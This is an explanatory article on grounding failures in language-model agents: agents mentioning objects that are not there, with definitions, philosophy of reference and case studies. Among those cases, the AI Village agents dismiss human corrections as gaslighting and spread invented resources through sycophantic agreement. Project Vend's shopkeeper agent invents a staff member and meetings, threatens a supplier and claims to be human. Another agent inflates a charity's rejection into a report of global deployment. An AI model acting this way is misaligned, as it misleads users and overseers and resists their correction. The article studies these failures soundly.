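# Grounding failures in language-model agents: talk about objects that are not there

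## What counts as referring to an object that is not there?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The program gives the model a description of its surroundings, the model produces text, and the program turns that text into an action or a message. Researchers and developers have used these agents as villagers in simulated towns, characters in games and helpers in simulated or real households. Many of their messages to each other, to players and to users are about objects, some of which do not exist. For example, an agent might offer to fill a kettle in a house that has no kettle, or send a player to a cave that is not in the game.

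Many papers use the term "object hallucination" when a model's output names an object missing from the scene the model received. "Grounding failure" is broader and also covers messages that are right only by luck. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when an agent mentions a real object that nothing in its input indicated, or mentions a missing object to report that it is missing. Anyone who wants to count or block these failures has to decide first whether such cases qualify, and that decision can change the count considerably.

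### From the world to the words

The world state is the environment's record of which objects exist, where they are and what condition they are in. An agent's observation is the part of the world state that it receives, and an agent that has received only part of the record works under partial observability. Saying that an agent "has seen" a cup means only that the cup has appeared in its input.

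*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the general loop. The program turns whatever the agent perceives into text. It then builds a prompt by filling a template with items from working memory, which is the data the program carries from one step to the next, and calls the model. The model returns a string, the program parses it into an action and executes it, and the cycle starts again. The model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between calls, so an agent "remembers" a cup only if the program mentions it again in the next prompt. The model continues the prompt using a learned probability distribution over the next word, so it can follow "I went to the" (Sumers and colleagues' example) with "market" or "beach" whether or not there is a market or a beach.

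PARTNR, a benchmark in which two agents cooperate on chores in simulated homes, provides a concrete example. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) added a message channel to it. Each agent keeps a private world graph, a tree of the house, its rooms, their furniture and the objects, which fills up as the agent explores. The tree omits rooms the agent has not visited and objects inside containers that nobody has opened. At each planning step, the model receives the task, the graph as text, a list of available tools and the history of its own thoughts and actions. It then produces a thought and an action, such as picking something up, opening a drawer or sending a message. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) uses the same benchmark, but both agents know the rooms and furniture from the start and have to find only the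 objects. This difference affects failure counts, because a remark about a counter in an unvisited room is fully supported by what the agent knows in this second set-up but has no support in the first.

The link from world to words can break at several points in this loop. The agent may never have been near the object, or the description it received may have left out something important. Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, imagine an agent that carries a box of eggs and asks whether there is a table nearby. An all-seeing partner replies that there is one to the left. The agent sets the box down, and the eggs slide off and break, because the table is missing a leg, which the reply didn't mention. Asking more questions would only partly help, since the agent would also have to ask whether the table is solid, or on fire. The prompt may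 also omit a cup that the agent saw many steps ago, because the program composes the prompt from only a subset of working memory.

The remaining gap is in how the model's output is handled, and it probably matters most for speech. When the model outputs an instruction to pick something up, the simulator has to find the target before it can carry out the instruction. When the model outputs a message, the software in Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's set-up appends the free text to a shared buffer with the sender's name and the time. It can deliver the message even if the nouns match nothing in the house, so an agent can discuss a stove that is not there.

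### A house with a closed door

Suppose a house has a kitchen, a hallway and a third room, whose door is shut. Agent A has seen the kitchen, which contains a table, a cup and a sink. Agent B has seen the hallway, which contains a lamp. The shut room contains a kettle that neither agent has seen. The house has no stove.

A can go wrong in this house in two ways. A **false reference** is a mention that presents an object as present when the world state does not contain it. An **unsupported reference** is a mention that presents an object as present when the speaker has neither observed it nor been told of it, whether or not it exists. In sets, let W be all the objects in the world state at the moment of the message, S the objects the speaker has seen, T the objects its partner has told it about, and M the objects the message presents as present. S and T together make up the speaker's belief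 set. Then

- the false references in the message are M − W, the things in M that are not in W;
- the unsupported references are M − (S ∪ T), the things in M that are in neither S nor T.

| Message from A | What A has to go on | Does the object exist? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cup is on the table." | A has seen the cup | yes | no failure |
| "There is a lamp in the hallway." | nothing | yes | unsupported |
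| "There is a lamp in the hallway." | B has mentioned the lamp | yes | no failure |
| "The kettle is in the next room." | nothing | yes | unsupported |
| "The stove is still on." | nothing | no | false and unsupported |
| "The stove is still on." | B has mentioned a stove | no | false |

A reference can be unsupported without being false, as with the kettle. It can be false but supported only if B has told A something untrue, as in the last row, or the world has changed since A looked. Otherwise, everything in A's belief set exists, so any object missing from W is also missing from the belief set, and every false reference is unsupported.

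The notation follows Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, with one correction. They define the mention set M of a message as a subset of the entities in the scene, so M cannot include a stove mentioned in a house that has none, although their metrics do handle hallucinated names. Here, M must also be able to include mentioned objects that match nothing in the scene.

A lucky guess still counts as a failure because A had no evidence for either the kettle or the stove. The two references differ only in whether the object is in the house, and A has no access to the house's contents. Checking for false references requires the full world state, which is available in a simulator but not in a real home, whereas checking for unsupported references requires only a log of what the agent received.

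General definitions of hallucination usually combine these comparisons into one. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every such definition assumes a reference world, relative to which each claim in an output is true, false or unknown. They count an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. If the reference is the world state, A's claim about a kettle in the next room is true and a claim about a stove there is false. If the reference is A's observations, both claims are unknown, so the test flags neither. (A claim about a stove *in the kitchen* would be false, because A has seen the whole kitchen.) As Liu and colleagues recount, research on text summarization has an older pair of terms for nearly the same distinction. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document, and an extrinsic one says something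 the source cannot verify. An unsupported reference is usually extrinsic when the agent's observations are treated as the source.

### False, or neither true nor false?

Both definitions depend on the word "presents", and a dispute that began in 1905 is relevant to how we read it. The dispute is about whether A has sent something false if A sends "The stove is hot" when there is no stove.

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, analyses "The F is G" as saying that there is an F, that there is at most one F, and that it is G. In symbols, this is ∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → x = y) ∧ Gx). His example was "the King of France is bald", at a time when France had no king. Russell held that the sentence is "plainly false" rather than nonsense, because it claims that there is a King of France and there is none.

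P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that people do not treat such sentences as false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he thought a listener would more likely reply "What do you mean?" or "You must be under a misapprehension". Someone who tells their family that the car will not start presupposes that the family has a car and is hardly informing them of it. If there is no car, the speaker has said nothing true or false. Cohen (2008), a handout on Strawson's paper, explains that for Russell the sentence about the bald king entails that there is a king, while for Strawson it presupposes one, and if there is no king, the speaker has not attributed baldness to anyone.

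Russell replied with a joke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004), about a law that bars from office anyone who considers it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. An atheist who took the post on the grounds that the sentence is neither true nor false would look "somewhat shifty". Intuitions about these sentences are unstable. People hesitate over "The present king of France is sitting in a chair", but they are readier to call the sentence false if the speaker points at a particular chair. Kai von Fintel and Stephen Yablo suggest that listeners provisionally add the king to their beliefs and check whether anything conflicts. Anders Schoubye has answered that context alone can change the judgment, since the hesitation over "a chair" goes away if someone has just remarked that all the royalty at a party are standing. Strawson came to doubt that formal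 argument could settle the matter.

Someone building a checker to label messages does not have to settle the dispute between Russell and Strawson but does have to choose a reading, and Russell's works better. Liu and colleagues' test counts only false claims. On Strawson's reading, "The stove is hot" has no truth value in a house without a stove, so the test would miss the worst kind of message. Russell's analysis treats "there is a stove" as a separate claim, which a program can look up to tell a missing stove from a cold one. His uniqueness clause is best dropped, because it would make "the cup is clean" false in a house with two cups. Philosophers have long raised the same complaint about "the table is covered with books", which nobody takes to mean that the world contains only one table.

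Strawson's account is still the better guide to how a message affects its recipient. "The stove is hot" takes the stove for granted, so the recipient, B, may come to take it for granted too, which linguists call accommodation. The useful correction from B is "What stove?", since "No, it's cold" also assumes there is a stove and would make things worse.

### Hard cases

Whether a sentence is a question does not settle which objects belong in M. An agent that asks "Is there a kettle?" does not assume there is one, so M is empty. If it asks "Is the kettle full?", it does assume there is a kettle, so the kettle belongs in M. Russell's distinction between primary and secondary occurrences is more helpful. A phrase has a secondary occurrence when it belongs to a proposition that is only part of what the speaker puts forward, as in "George IV wished to know whether one and only one man wrote *Waverley*".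 The speaker reports what the king wanted to know without claiming that exactly one man wrote the book.

Denials divide in the same way. On one reading, "The King of France is not bald" means that there is a king with hair, which is false. On the other, it means that there is no bald king of France, which is true. "There is no stove" has only the harmless reading, and it may be the most useful message A could send. Sumers and colleagues mention an agent that stored the note "there is no dishwasher in kitchen" after a failed attempt, to help it do better on later ones. A checker that merely searched for the word "dishwasher" would flag that note. "The stove isn't on" is ambiguous, but a partner will normally picture a stove that is off, so the sensible default is to count it as a reference. The definitions also leave out wrongful denials. If A sends "There is no kettle in this house" with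 no basis, and there is a kettle, the message is false but presents no object. It is therefore neither a false reference nor an unsupported one, and needs its own label.

A plan can also present an object as being there. "I'll fetch the kettle from the next room" does this, but "I'll look for a kettle" does not. "I'll look for *the* kettle" is unclear, since "the" may just point back to a kettle in the task description. This ambiguity affects published counts. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür sort mentions into four classes by which of the two partners has seen the object, and they describe the class of objects neither has seen as "hallucinated or forecasted". M should exclude guesses that A marks as guesses. Liu and colleagues insist that whoever extracts claims from an output must not turn "X is likely true" into "X is true", and "there's probably a kettle next door" is a reasonable remark in a house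 with an unopened room.

Using a synonym is not a grounding failure. If A calls the cup "the mug", the object in M is still the cup, but a checker that compares words instead of objects will report a missing mug. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür avoid most of this by matching handles, the exact identifiers a simulator gives its objects, such as picture_frame_0, and by having a language model check a sample. However, matching handles misses objects that a message describes in ordinary words. Misnaming is harder to classify. The philosopher Keith Donnellan argued in 1966 that a speaker in a courtroom who nods at the defendant and says "The murderer of Smith is insane" has referred to the defendant, guilty or not. Saul Kripke answered that the speaker *meant* the defendant but literally said something about the murderer, whoever that is. We can ask people whom they meant, but for an agent the practical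 substitute is to look at its input. If A has seen a jug on the table and writes "the kettle on the table", B will probably find the jug, and the error is one of description.

Suppose B carries the cup into the hallway while A is not looking, and A then sends "The cup is on the table". A's sentence makes a false claim about the cup's location, but the reference is neither false nor unsupported, because the cup exists and A has seen it. Some will find that too lenient, because a partner who goes to the table won't find the cup there. A stricter checker could compare each mention with the contents of the room it names, and it would report more failures from the same log. If B instead throws the cup out of the house, A's sentence becomes a false reference, though still a supported one because A did see the cup. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's sets only grow, so an object stays in an agent's record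 permanently once the agent has observed it. In a world where objects can be eaten, burned or broken, the record also needs to include when the agent observed each one.

The definitions also exclude false claims about an object's condition. "The cup is clean", sent about a dirty cup, still refers to a real cup. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür keep the set of entities separate from attributes such as clean, filled or powered on. This separation is useful because mentioning an absent object calls for a list of objects, while misdescribing a known object calls for fresh information about it. The separation doesn't rank errors by harm, since the eggs in the story broke even though every mention was of a real object.

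Whether a statement about fiction is correct depends on which world it is checked against. Russell's theory treats "Hamlet" like the King of France, so any straightforward statement about Hamlet is false, which doesn't help a checker in a game. Liu and colleagues start from a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. The reply is right about the real world but wrong according to the passage. The same issue arises when an agent plays a blacksmith. If the blacksmith tells a bedtime story about a dragon in a cave, nobody should search the map for the dragon. If the blacksmith tells a player that there is a cave north of the village, the agent is still speaking in character, but the claim should be checked against the game's world state because the player will walk north. The two cases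 differ in whether the listener could reasonably act on the message inside the environment. Some messages, such as a villager's rumor, will be borderline, and a checker should put them in a separate category.

### Two senses of "grounding"

The word "grounding" has at least two established meanings in this area, and a conversation can succeed at one while failing at the other.

In one sense, grounding connects symbols to things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990 with a thought experiment, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Someone tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every word leads only to other words, so the learner never reaches the things the words stand for. Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything except to the people who read them. Coelho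 Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of grounding and argue that the problem concerns referential grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to the world. They also argue that some language models, even ones trained only on text, can have it.

Grounding failures in agents raise the more modest question of whether the object an agent mentions is there. Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right and the word "stove" in A's messages does mean stove, the house still has no stove. A message has to mean something about stoves before it can be wrong about them, so settling Harnad's problem in the machine's favor would not remove any false references.

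Grounding in the other sense happens in conversation. The psychologist Herbert Clark holds that people who talk rely on common ground, which he defines as "the sum of their mutual, common or joint knowledge, beliefs and suppositions" (quoted in Skantze and Doğruöz, 2023, *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*). Speakers add to this common ground by checking, nodding and asking again until both sides accept that the listener has understood. Part of common ground rests on what the speakers perceive together. Two people in the same kitchen can both see the cup without mentioning it, but agents in different rooms lack this shared perception. The two senses of grounding can support each other. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of someone who points at a flower and says that it is a dahlia. The listener connects the word to the flower,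 and the two people establish a shared understanding of what the word refers to.

A message can also be grounded in the conversational sense but not in the house, or the reverse. Suppose the house has no stove, but A sends "The stove is still on" and B replies "Understood, I'll turn it off". The conversation succeeds because B has understood A and shown it, and both agents can now treat the stove as shared information, but the exchange is worthless as a report on the house. If A sends "The cup is on the table" and B never reads the message, the reference is sound but nothing has entered the common ground. "Grounding failure" concerns the tie between message and house, so smooth conversation between agents is no evidence against it. An acknowledgment from B may do harm, because it puts A's mistake into the history that both models will read at the next step.

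Engineers also use "grounding" in other ways. Sumers and colleagues call any procedure that acts on the environment, or brings feedback from it into memory, a grounding action. They include dialogue, so A's message about the stove counts as one. Some chatbot developers score "groundedness", meaning agreement with authoritative outside sources, which Skantze and Doğruöz warn readers not to confuse with common ground. A's remark about the kettle would agree with a complete inventory of the house, even though A had no basis for it.

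## What do agents say when nothing tells them what is around them?

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten language-model agents on an empty grid, with no task and nobody to talk to but each other. In fewer than twenty steps, the agents were talking about a cave, a treasure, some trees and a hill. Their paper, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, tested whether identical agents would develop different personalities by talking, so the invented objects were a side result. They are still an unusually clear example of this kind of invention, and the paper prints enough messages and memories to trace how an invented object spreads between agents.

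### Ten agents on an empty grid

The grid measured 50 by 50 cells and contained only the ten agents. It wrapped around, so an agent that walked off one edge came back on the opposite one. All the agents ran on Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in July 2023. The agents started without memories or personalities and differed only in their names and random starting positions. The main run lasted 100 steps.

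At each step, the program called the model three times per agent. One prompt asked for a message to nearby agents, one for a summary of the agent's situation, which became its memory, and one for a move (one cell in any of four directions, or staying put). All three prompts contained the agent's name, coordinates and latest memory. The message and memory prompts also contained any messages from nearby agents. An agent was nearby if it was at most 5 cells away both horizontally and vertically, a range that covers about 5% of the grid. If nobody was in range, the prompt contained the words "No Messages".

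Each new summary replaced the old one, so the model's only record of an agent's past was the latest summary and the most recent messages, all written by the same model. The only new information from the environment was the agent's coordinates. If an agent had walked to where it believed there was a cave, its coordinates would have changed, but nothing in the prompt would have shown that the cave was missing.

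### How the cave and the treasure spread

| Object | First appears | Sender | What the message presented |
|---|---|---|---|
| cave | step 4 | agent 4 or agent 2 | a nearby cave system offering resources and shelter |
| treasure | step 10 | agent 0 | a hidden treasure or secret for the group to find |
| trees | step 16 | agent 0 | trees around the group, in a pattern like a map |
| hill | step 19 | agent 2 | an oddly shaped hill that could serve as a lookout |

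It is unclear which agent sent the cave message. The paper's caption lists agent 2 as the sender, but in the message the sender introduces itself as agent 4 and mentions hearing from agent 2. Either the caption is wrong or the model got its own agent's name wrong. The sender also offers information about a nearby water source, which did not exist either.

Takata and colleagues grouped agents into clusters, joining any two that were within message range. The cave and the hill appeared in a cluster around agents 2, 4 and 6, and the treasure and the trees appeared in another around agents 0 and 1. All ten agents ran on the same model with almost the same prompts, so if they had come up with these words independently, the same objects should have appeared in both clusters, but none of the four that the paper plots did.

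The messages are better evidence that agents picked up each other's inventions. At step 19, agent 2 welcomed agent 6's suggestion of "a hidden underground bunker nearby" before proposing the hill. Agent 0 first mentioned the treasure at step 10, and by step 16 it was replying to a neighbor's summary and suggesting that the trees, a later invention, might be a clue to where the treasure was.

Agent 0's memory changed even more than its messages. In its summary at step 1, the agent described the size of the field, concluded, "I am surrounded by empty space", and recorded that it had no specific goal. By step 100 the summary described ten agents exploring "a mysterious field" in an alliance to find a hidden treasure, with a voting system, rotating leaders and regular check-ins. It assigned agent 0 to investigate the pattern in the trees and agent 2 to take charge of a "small, intricate design"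 near the center of the field. The summary did not mark the treasure as a guess or record that agent 0 had mentioned it first.

This sequence exposes a weakness in the idea of an unsupported reference. The first mention of the cave was false and unsupported, but once the neighbors had read it, their own mentions counted as supported. If a neighbor replied about the cave, the original sender's later mentions counted as supported too. A checker that tests only whether an agent has seen or heard of an object would flag the first message and pass everything after it. To catch the later false mentions, it would have to trace each report back to an agent's observation.

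### Does more talk mean more invention?

Takata and colleagues also varied the message range from 0 to 25 in steps of 5, with ten runs at each setting. At 0, no messages got through, while a range of 25 covered the whole wrap-around grid, so every agent heard every other. The number of hallucinations and the diversity of messages rose with the range, but the number of distinct hashtags, which the agents had also begun to copy from each other, fell. Takata and colleagues suggest that hallucinations may help agents keep up a varied conversation.

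The rise is hard to interpret, though. According to the journal version, Takata and colleagues gave the messages to another model, GPT-4o, defined hallucinations as "words about features or objects in the environment", and had it count them. This method does not separate new inventions from repetitions. If one agent mentions a cave and nine others can hear it, a single invention can produce ten mentions, so the count could rise with range even if the agents invented nothing more. The definition would also cover the true statement "there are no trees here". The paper does not report checking GPT-4o's choices against a person's. Readers can still see, without relying on the count, that the printed messages present a cave and trees as real.

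The paper also doesn't explain why agent 9 wrote about caves. "Cave system" was one of its most frequent phrases, though according to the description of the clusters, it was near other agents only in the first step. The first cave message came at step 4, so agent 9 would have had to invent a cave of its own. However, agent 2's message at step 19 agrees with a suggestion from agent 9, as if the two were in contact. If isolated agents often wrote about caves in the runs at range 0, some of the apparent spread was probably coincidence, but the paper gives only totals for those runs, not counts by word.

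Inventing a cave is a more serious failure if a prompt told the agents that the field was empty, because the model then contradicted its input instead of filling a gap. According to the paper, the prompts contained the agent's state, instructions, memory and messages. The paper doesn't mention a statement that the field was empty. Agent 0's remark about empty space follows directly from its account of the field's size and edges ("This means that..."), so it reads like the model's own inference. The model therefore seems more likely to have been filling a gap. A second condition, in which every prompt said that the field contains only agents, would have been informative and easy to add.

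The greatest limitation is the model, Llama 2 7B, which was small even in 2023 and is now more than three years old. Takata and colleagues mention that GPT-4 also preferred certain directions of movement, but they give no count of invented objects for any other model.

### Newer agent societies

No one seems to have repeated the count with a 2025 or 2026 model. The closest study from the same laboratory is *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), a larger simulation in which 20 GPT-4o agents spent 1,000 steps on a 50 by 50 grid. The grid had a bar at its center, and the prompt told the agents about the bar but did not describe the rest of the grid. Hashtags spread again, and the messages quoted in the paper are mostly about the bar, with agents inviting each other in, waiting outside or enjoying the atmosphere. None of these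 messages mentions a cave. That could be because GPT-4o is a better model or because the agents had something real to talk about, but the study did not measure invented objects.

The timeline of the four objects comes from one run of the first experiment, so the cave might not come back if someone ran it again. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) criticize most published findings about agent societies for the same reliance on a single run. They ran a society of 50 agents on Qwen3.5-122B, a much larger model, ten times from the same starting conditions, and found that 32 of the 37 society-level properties they measured were stable across the runs. Their agents live on three simulated social media platforms and have no physical surroundings, so the study can't show whether the cave would come back. But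 it does test how much an agent's memory affects its behavior. When the researchers gave one agent another's accumulated memories, its measured behavior moved about 60% of the way toward the donor's. That makes it more plausible that agent 0's summaries kept the treasure hunt going.

The closest newer parallel comes from the AI Village. In this project, the research group AI Digest gives models from several companies their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal. In spring 2025, four agents were trying to organize an event for 100 people. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* recounts how o3, an OpenAI model, invented a budget, a phone and a mailing list of 93 people. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people repeatedly told them that it had never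 existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's help desk.

In AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the same weeks, an organizer tells the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the sign-ups they thought they had lost, "and then you all recorded it to your memory". In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky estimates that the agents wasted more than eight hours on the list and blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the belief to every agent.

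Unlike the agents on the grid, these could check. They searched their shared drive and found nothing, but a lost file would also produce an empty result, so the search did not settle whether the file had ever existed. The human corrections should have settled it, but they were only more text for the models to weigh against several memories that agreed with each other.

Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the village as an outside observer and describes how its memory works. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it. After enough rounds of this, the file keeps the conclusions but loses the doubts attached to them. Kozobarich also describes agents that spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated and treated the human correction as gaslighting.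 In a history written later, one agent praised the group because it "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

Lost doubts cannot be the whole explanation, however. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a case in which the charity Heifer International turned down a benefits calculator that the agents had built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The claim grew over dozens of emails until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1 wrote this even though the memory in its prompt contained the rejection as well as Sonnet's claim.

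There are signs of improvement. Tekofsky writes that GPT-5.2, which joined the village in late 2025, had not invented resources such as phones or budgets, unlike o3, which regularly did. The organizers eventually removed o3 because it kept spreading false information. But the village runs one copy of each model with one history, and Tekofsky presents its episodes as proof that a behavior can happen, not as a measure of how often it does. We still don't know how today's models would fill an empty field, though it would be easy to test.

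### Characters that cannot see the game

A game character is often talking to a person who can see the game world and will notice when the character gets it wrong. *Towards a Holodeck-style Simulation Game* (Shams, Summers-Stay and colleagues, 2023) reported this problem early. Its characters improvised when they had no relevant context, and the results often had nothing to do with the generated world.

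In *Collaborative Quest Completion with LLM-driven Non-Player Characters in Minecraft*, Rao, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 28 experienced players to complete a quest with the help of two characters that ran on GPT-4. Elena, a village healer, sends the player to rescue Alaric, who is stuck on a floating island full of spiders. Each character's prompt contained a backstory, a goal, a description of the opening scene, and a list of game functions it could call, such as mining a block or handing over an item. GPT-4 received no images. It could get a few facts through the functions, but it had no live data on where its character was relative to the player or whether the character was under attack.

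The opening scene therefore stayed in the prompt after it had stopped being true. In one session, monsters had pushed Alaric away from his starting point. When the player asked Alaric where he was, he answered, "I'm right next to you now!", and the player replied that he definitely was not. Another player told Elena that the game had just announced that a spider had killed her. She answered that it must be a mistake, because she was fine and still in the village.

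These errors concern the position and condition of real characters rather than missing objects. The invented directions are a clearer grounding failure. A player asked Alaric how to reach him. GPT-4 wrote a short-term goal for the character every six turns, and this time the goal was to guide the player "by describing landmarks and directions", but the prompt contained no landmarks near him. Alaric told the player to look for a large tree with hanging vines, climb the vines and find a stone tower at the top. Rao and colleagues class the directions as hallucinated. They would be unsupported even if some tree or tower had happened to match.

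The system contributed to this error by requiring landmarks that it had not supplied. The prompts included the rule "Do not invent new NPCs" (non-player characters), but no rule covered trees or towers. Rao and colleagues found in early trials that listing such constraints reduced hallucination.

Players often supplied the missing information or objects themselves. One told Alaric to walk up a staircase out of a pit. He asked for some blocks to step on, and the player put them down. Others warned the characters about a creeper or a zombie, and the characters responded as if they could see it. After a zombie warning, Elena asked for help and equipped a pickaxe. This is sensible, since the player can see and the character can't, but it didn't always work. Elena accepted what she was told about the zombie but not about the spider that had killed her. After Alaric fell into a hole somewhere else,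 another player complained that he still talked as if he were on the island with the spiders.

### Telling the character whether its action worked

The earlier system that Rao and colleagues built on treated every action as successful. If the function for handing over an item failed, the character would still announce that it had given the item to the player. Their new version put the function's result into the prompt for the next reply, together with a few examples of how to respond. One example pairs the result "do not have iron_pickaxe" with an apology for not having it.

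In the logs, characters use this information. When Elena failed to hand over some cobblestone, she told the player she didn't know why it hadn't worked and suggested trying again. In the survey afterwards, players said this made errors easier to accept and encouraged them to keep talking to the characters.

The fix covered only what was in the reports. When a player asked about a chest, Elena's program checked her own inventory instead. The call worked, and she described her own belongings as the contents of the chest. The player answered that the chest held a different pickaxe and 64 blocks of cobblestone, and Elena decided she must have looked in the wrong chest. In another session, Alaric insisted he had already dropped a sword that the player could see in his hand. Rao and colleagues did not run a version without the feedback or count false statements, so the evidence for the improvement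 is limited to excerpts and the contrast with the older system. It is still fairly convincing, because a model that never receives the result of an action can only guess at it.

Only 7 of the 28 players finished the quest. Many ran out of time or got stuck building the path to the island, so the low completion rate should not be blamed on the characters' false statements. But several players disliked how little the characters knew about their surroundings, and one called them "adamantly incorrect at times" about the contents of a chest and the other character's location.

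### A shopkeeper without a body

The agents on the grid and in Minecraft lacked information, but an agent can also invent things that contradict its prompt. This happened in a shop that Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, managed a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work. The system prompt included the sentence "You are a digital agent" and a note that people at Andon Labs could restock and inspect the machine. The shop's full history was too long for the model's input, so Claudius kept notes.

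Some of the things Claudius invented were ordinary business details. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. On March 31, 2025, it referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. During the same overnight exchange, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign the original contract in person.

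The next morning Claudius announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes soon described a meeting with them that never happened, in which they supposedly told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, Claudius went back to running the shop and stopped claiming to be human.

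Sarah and the blazer are false references by any definition. The visit and the meeting are invented events, which object-based definitions don't cover, although they would mislead a listener just as badly. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but notes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius believed it was using email when it was using Slack. The prompt accurately described Claudius as a digital agent, but as in the village, a true statement in the prompt did not prevent these errors.

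The second installment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a longer period with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It mentions the blazer but does not describe anything like it happening again. The model, the instructions and the tools had all changed, so any of these could explain the difference. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. In the first phase, it had just replied with a low price and an optimistic date. Claudius was still easy to mislead. During a vote on a name for a second agent, which would be the shop's chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. When the name "Big Mihir" was then suggested instead, Claudius announced that Mihir, a member of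 staff, was now the actual chief executive.

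## How often do cooperating agents mention things neither has seen?

The most detailed count comes from Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, who studied household agents that work on tasks with a partner. About two thirds of the objects that their program found in the agents' messages had been seen by neither agent. The agents also completed fewer tasks when they could talk than when they could not, which the researchers attribute to the mentions of unseen objects. But the count combines several kinds of mention, some of which are probably not failures, and the link between these mentions and the lower completion rate is weaker than it looks.

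### Two agents in one house

The partners are a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Each has its own planner, starts in a different room and keeps a private world graph. Both can search, carry, open and close things, but only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch anything on, so the four-legged robot has a good reason to tell its partner if it finds a dirty cup. Motor skills always work in this set-up, so tasks fail only because of the agents' decisions.

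The researchers compared silent agents with two ways of talking. With costed messages, sending a message is an action, so an agent that talks does nothing else that turn. With free messages, the model returns a message and an action in the same response, so talking doesn't use up a turn. The researchers also tested each way of talking with a prompt that encouraged more talk, which made five conditions in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran under all five, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large ran under three. These models all date from 2024.

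The tasks were 100 episodes from PARTNR, with a limit of 10,000 simulator steps each. (A conference poster by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür repeats the results but gives the limit as 2,000. One of the episodes they print ran for 6,869 steps, so 10,000 is more likely.)

### Four classes of mention

A program searched the messages for handles and sorted each mention by who had seen the object at that moment. In the house with the closed door, A has seen the kitchen and B the hallway. If A mentions the cup in the kitchen, that is "sender only". If A mentions B's lamp, that is "receiver only", and the kettle behind the closed door is "neither". These are the counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

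| Who had seen the object | Costed messages | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| both agents | 110 (22%) | 95 (25%) |
| sender only | 59 (12%) | 31 (8%) |
| receiver only | 5 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
| neither | 337 (66%) | 245 (65%) |
| total | 511 | 375 |

Only "sender only" mentions give the partner new information about an object. Mentions of objects both agents have seen can still be useful, since agents have to name a cup to agree on who will wash it. Among mentions of objects the sender had seen, 59 of 169 were new to the partner when sending a message used a turn, compared with 31 of 126 when it didn't. In the logs, agents that could send messages without using a turn kept sending almost identical status updates.

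### Measuring whether the agents' pictures of the house agree

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's other measures compare the two agents' records of the house. Let S_A and S_B be the objects each agent has seen. **Observation convergence** is the number of objects in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

OC = |S_A ∩ S_B| / |S_A ∪ S_B|

**Belief convergence** (BC) is the same ratio for the agents' belief sets, which also include whatever the partner has mentioned. The **alignment gap** is BC − OC. It is zero for silent agents, so it is meant to isolate what talking adds.

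Suppose A has seen items 1 to 8, and B has seen items 1 to 6, 9 and 10. Both have seen six of the ten items, so OC is 0.60. A then mentions items 7 and 8. B's belief set grows to all ten items, eight of which are also in A's set, so BC is 8/10 = 0.80 and the gap is +0.20. Next, A names four things that neither agent has seen. These enter B's belief set but not A's, because an agent's messages do not add to its own set. The agents still share eight items, but now out of fourteen, so BC falls to 0.57 and the gap falls to −0.03.

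If B repeats the four names in its reply, they enter A's belief set as well, and BC rises to 12/14 = 0.86, higher than before A named anything unseen. Oddly, two agents that share invented objects therefore get a higher alignment score than two agents that invent none.

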